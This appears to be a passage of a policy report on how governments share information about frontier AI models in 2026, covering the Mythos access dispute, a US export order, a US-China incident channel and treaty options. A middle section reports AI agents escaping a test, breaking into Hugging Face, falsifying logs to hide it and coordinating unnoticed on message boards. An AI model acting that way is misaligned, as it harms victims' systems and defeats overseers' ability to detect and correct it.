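| US Under Secretary, if the FRONTIER Act's July text became law | Incident reports and confidential risk reports | State attorneys general who opt in | Federal rules on joining and secure transmission |
| AI safety institutes | Research, test methods and some results | Partner institutes and the Network | Domestic law and contracts with developers |
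| Developers | Their own documents and access to their models | Any government they choose | Export controls, classification and their own contracts |

For now, foreign governments learn most about unreleased models through the last of these routes. Britain's institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A developer's home government can still interfere. The US government asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers, but had reportedly reversed that request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

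## What happens when no treaty covers the information

Foreign governments that want to know about an unreleased model mostly have to ask the company that built it. The European Commission spent months in 2026 asking about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. In June, the US government issued an order that determined for 18 days who could use the model.

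Access to a model is different from disclosure of documents about it, though accounts of the dispute often mix up the two. An agency with access can run the model, for example to search its own country's hospital systems for weaknesses, but may learn nothing about how the developer protects the weights from theft. The developer's documents can describe those protections, but an agency that has only the documents can't repeat any of the tests. European finance officials also had a more urgent interest in the flaws that Mythos had already found in software their banks were using.

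### Mythos from April to early June

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April and limited it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that the early members were about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies, and that some British financial institutions joined later. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model early. In May it was still the only European authority to have tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

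According to *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*, a second-hand summary, Bloomberg reported on 16 April that finance officials and bankers outside the United States feared they would hear less about Mythos than their American counterparts. How much detail the Americans had isn't publicly known. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank later pressed for access. In June the G7 leaders called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information on frontier AI, as MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* reports.

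By mid-May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't tell journalists whether the Commission had formally asked for it. OpenAI offered access to its own cybersecurity model unprompted. LaCasse writes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August.

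The head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, nevertheless told Parliament that her office's analysis had found significant capabilities in Mythos. The office had no access to Mythos at the time, so it must have relied mainly on what Anthropic had published or said in meetings. From that information, the office could tell that it had a problem, but not which European systems were at risk.

European Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that a final decision on access to Anthropic's Mythos model would likely need further approval, presumably from the US government. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).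 Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access yet.

### The American order of 12 June

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 was a related model released to the public only days earlier. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

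The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed the case, officials had published neither the order nor their reasons, so other governments had only the company's account.

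Britain was better informed than most, because its institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this gave it no influence. When Downing Street asked for a British exemption, the White House replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The same article lists ENISA among the bodies that lost access, which is probably wrong, since ENISA was still negotiating its terms. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that ENISA planned to meet Anthropic on 18 June.

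The order was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department often sends such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this one was unusual because it treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and treated letting a foreigner use the model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal authority.

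On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos, and on 30 June it ended the controls on both models (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

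The administration lifted an export ban in exchange for one company's promise to report malicious activity, which is in effect a disclosure duty. No other government has a right to see those reports.

### What Europe received

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September and may use it only for defence. Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it did not give to ENISA or, reportedly, to the British institute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

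ENISA can now look for security flaws in European networks, but the AI Office supervises Anthropic and has been able to demand access to models since August. The Commission, however, attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" and did not mention its new powers. Anthropic could argue that those powers don't cover Mythos 5, because the EU's duties apply to models on the European market. The AI Office could reply that Fable 5 is on sale in Europe and, as Techzine describes it, is the same model with more restrictions.

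Many Europeans concluded instead that Europe needs its own models. The French AI and Digital Council's June note, *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), called for states to prioritise control of their digital dependencies. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* similarly argues that defenders of critical networks need alternatives to technology that Washington can cut off. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission hopes for about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and other technology over ten years, but has not yet confirmed how it would finance this. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects that the episode was probably a security problem in need of governance, and that countries well beyond Europe share the dependency.

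A European model would protect Europe from another sudden loss of service, but the case for disclosure would remain because having that model would not show the EU what American models can do to European networks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Early accounts, such as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), describe an agent running on two OpenAI models. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Reuters later reported that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they had falsified logs to hide their activity. In August OpenAI revealed that agents had coordinated for months on message boards that nobody had noticed.

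Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI could have sent the office a confidential report without his knowledge, so his complaint doesn't prove that regulators were uninformed. But a European association of small technology companies also described Europe's response as "silent". The EU also could not have counted on California to pass on a report.

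An official in Nairobi could read the blog post as soon as an official in Brussels could. But OpenAI decided what to include, and important facts came out only later.

Deciding who should receive an incident report is easier than deciding who should receive a general safety file, because a break-in has a victim in a particular place, while nearly every state has some interest in whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Few people would dispute that Australia should see the agent's logs, even though it has no frontier disclosure law. The AI laws in Europe and the American states give it no right to them, but its police could ask for American help under ordinary treaties on criminal investigations.

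### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have no treaty on exchanging information about AI, but in September 2026 they agreed to warn each other of incidents. After President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcement by China's State Council, which described the same arrangements in almost the same words but kept the term "AI". The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

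US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two presidents then met in Shenzhen, after which Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

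Warning another government requires much less legal preparation than exchanging filings. An American official could tell the Chinese government which servers an escaped agent was attacking without revealing any of the developer's secrets. But the official has to know about the attack first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, so federal officials depend on companies' goodwill, on deals like the one with Anthropic, and on whatever California passes on.

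The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as serious. Triolo suggested that an alert might follow whenever an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Triolo's test would require an alert to Beijing, but Chan's might not unless the losses were large.

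### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement on AI safety. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will adopt during Britain's 2027 presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI benefits the public. Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reports that in September Burnham had described the goal as one set of global principles and standards for transparency and access.

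The aim on openness covers what developers must tell governments and the public, but not what governments must tell each other. If OpenAI told the US government about an incident in Jakarta, the compact as Burnham has outlined it would not clearly oblige the US government to tell Indonesia.

The leaders' summit is scheduled for 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham has accepted that the world can't wait that long to act. The British institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. G20 agreements are usually political commitments, so the compact probably wouldn't authorise any regulator to send a confidential file abroad. It could still give G20 members, including the United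 States and China, a shared definition of an incident.

### Four ways to manage without a treaty

Governments can combine these approaches, and the larger ones already do.

| Approach | Who gains | Who is left out | Risk of leaks | If one state forbids what another demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state demands its own filing | Large markets and states where the developer has staff or assets | States that the developer can afford to ignore | Rises with every office that holds a copy | The developer breaks one law or leaves one market |
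| The developer files with one trusted state | That state, and the developer, which files once | States that the trusted one has no wish to help | Lowest, though the single archive is a rich target | The trusted state's law usually decides |
| The company briefs governments as it chooses | Close allies and important customers | Governments that the company has no reason to please | Depends on how carefully the company picks recipients | The briefings stop |
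| The developer publishes everything it safely can | Everyone, including small states | Officials who need the dangerous details | None for public material, but attackers can read it too | A ban works before publication, but hardly afterwards |

Separate filings resemble the local filing that tax law allows when exchange fails. They suit the EU because it can fine a developer and restrict its sales. But they create more copies of sensitive files, and each office needs staff who can understand those files. The AI Office's safety team has 38 staff, according to Soares, and few governments could match even that.

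Separate demands also produce the sharpest legal conflicts. Suppose the AI Office asked for the full record of a successful jailbreak, and the Commerce Department told the developer that the record was controlled technology. The American definition includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, as Mayer Brown explains, and in June the department read its powers broadly. The developer could apply for a licence and ask the AI Office to wait. If neither government gave way, the developer would risk an EU fine for withholding the record and American penalties for sharing it. In June, Anthropic obeyed the US government immediately and cut off every customer in the process, which suggests that an American company would do the same in this case.

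Filing with a single trusted state would suit material that is too dangerous to copy. One office could read the full results of a weapons test and send other governments a short conclusion. The United States is the obvious choice for American developers, but other governments would then know only what it chose to tell them. Some of them might find Britain more acceptable, and Burnham has offered his institute's expertise to other countries. However, the institute has no general power to compel a filing, and China is unlikely to accept Britain's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

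Mythos is the best example of a company choosing whom to brief. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Project Glasswing had about 150 members in more than 15 countries by mid-July. That left out most of the world. Competition between companies can help governments get information. OpenAI's offer in May gave the Commission an example to cite to Anthropic, which made its own offer about three weeks later, though the timing may have been a coincidence. A company that briefs by choice can also share things that no form would require, but it decides which version a government sees, how much, and when.

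Publication requires the least new law, since most existing rules on frontier AI already call for some of it. It is also hard to reverse, because American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. Even if a later order stopped foreigners from using a model, it could not easily stop them from reading about it. The drawback is that a hospital's security team may need the details that the developer leaves out.

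### States with little market power

Suppose Ghana required frontier developers to file their test results with its government, and a company with no staff in the country ignored the law. Ghana could threaten to block the model, but the company would lose very little revenue, while Ghanaian businesses would lose a tool they relied on. A single trusted state might overlook Ghana when sharing results, and a company choosing whom to brief probably would too, so publication is the only one of the four approaches that Ghana can count on.

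Such a state could ask for less by requiring any developer that sells a model there to send a copy of every non-confidential document it files elsewhere and to name a contact who will respond to incidents affecting systems in the country. The developer would have to write almost nothing new, so it would have little reason to leave the market. Ghana would still get no confidential evidence, but it would know whom to call if a ministry's network went down.

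Small states would have more influence if they acted with their neighbours. The members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian association, could adopt a single disclosure form for a market of more than 600 million people, which developers would be reluctant to leave. They would need to agree on who reads the filings, and Singapore would be a sensible choice because it already has an AI safety institute. The poorest members might then depend on Singapore much as they now depend on Washington, but they would at least have a say in the rules.

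### Whether a treaty is the remedy

A treaty could fill the gaps in the improvised arrangements of 2026. It would give an official clear authority to send a file and oblige the recipient to protect it. It could also give a small state a right to information that it now gets only as a favour, and specify in advance which government's rule developers must follow when two conflict.

A treaty might not have changed much in June, however. Governments seldom give up the right to withhold something on national security grounds, and the Commerce Department cited those grounds. A treaty that covered only documents would not have given ENISA access to Mythos either. Allies could realistically have expected at most advance notice and an explanation. Even that would have let Britain compare the American evidence with its own tests of Fable's safeguards.

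Slow negotiation is a serious difficulty. ENISA's negotiations over a single model lasted so long that Anthropic had a newer version by the time testing began. Governments can't renegotiate a treaty for every model release, so the treaty would have to set out broad types of information and let officials update the thresholds and forms.

The two states that matter most to a treaty, the United States and China, may not join it. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Without the United States, a treaty would lack the government with the most power over most frontier developers.

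The remaining members would still have something to exchange, because American developers have to file with the AI Office. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea could receive some of that material through the AI Act's existing gateway for foreign regulators. Washington could retaliate, however, or limit what American companies may file in Brussels. Trump has already warned the EU that it will pay "a very big price" for fining Google under its digital competition rules, according to Soares.

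A treaty limited to incidents might be much quicker to agree on. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect in October. Both the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. The convention requires a state to warn others of an accident that may send dangerous radiation across their borders, but does not require it to share its reactor designs. A similar treaty on AI could cover incidents that reach another country's systems and leave test results and safeguards to slower negotiations.

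AI incidents may be harder to detect than nuclear accidents, which weakens the comparison between them. Swedish instruments picked up radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident, so other governments could tell that something had happened. If an AI agent falsifies its logs, its victims may see no sign of the incident. Each member of an AI treaty would therefore have to require its own developers to report incidents, since a government can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about.
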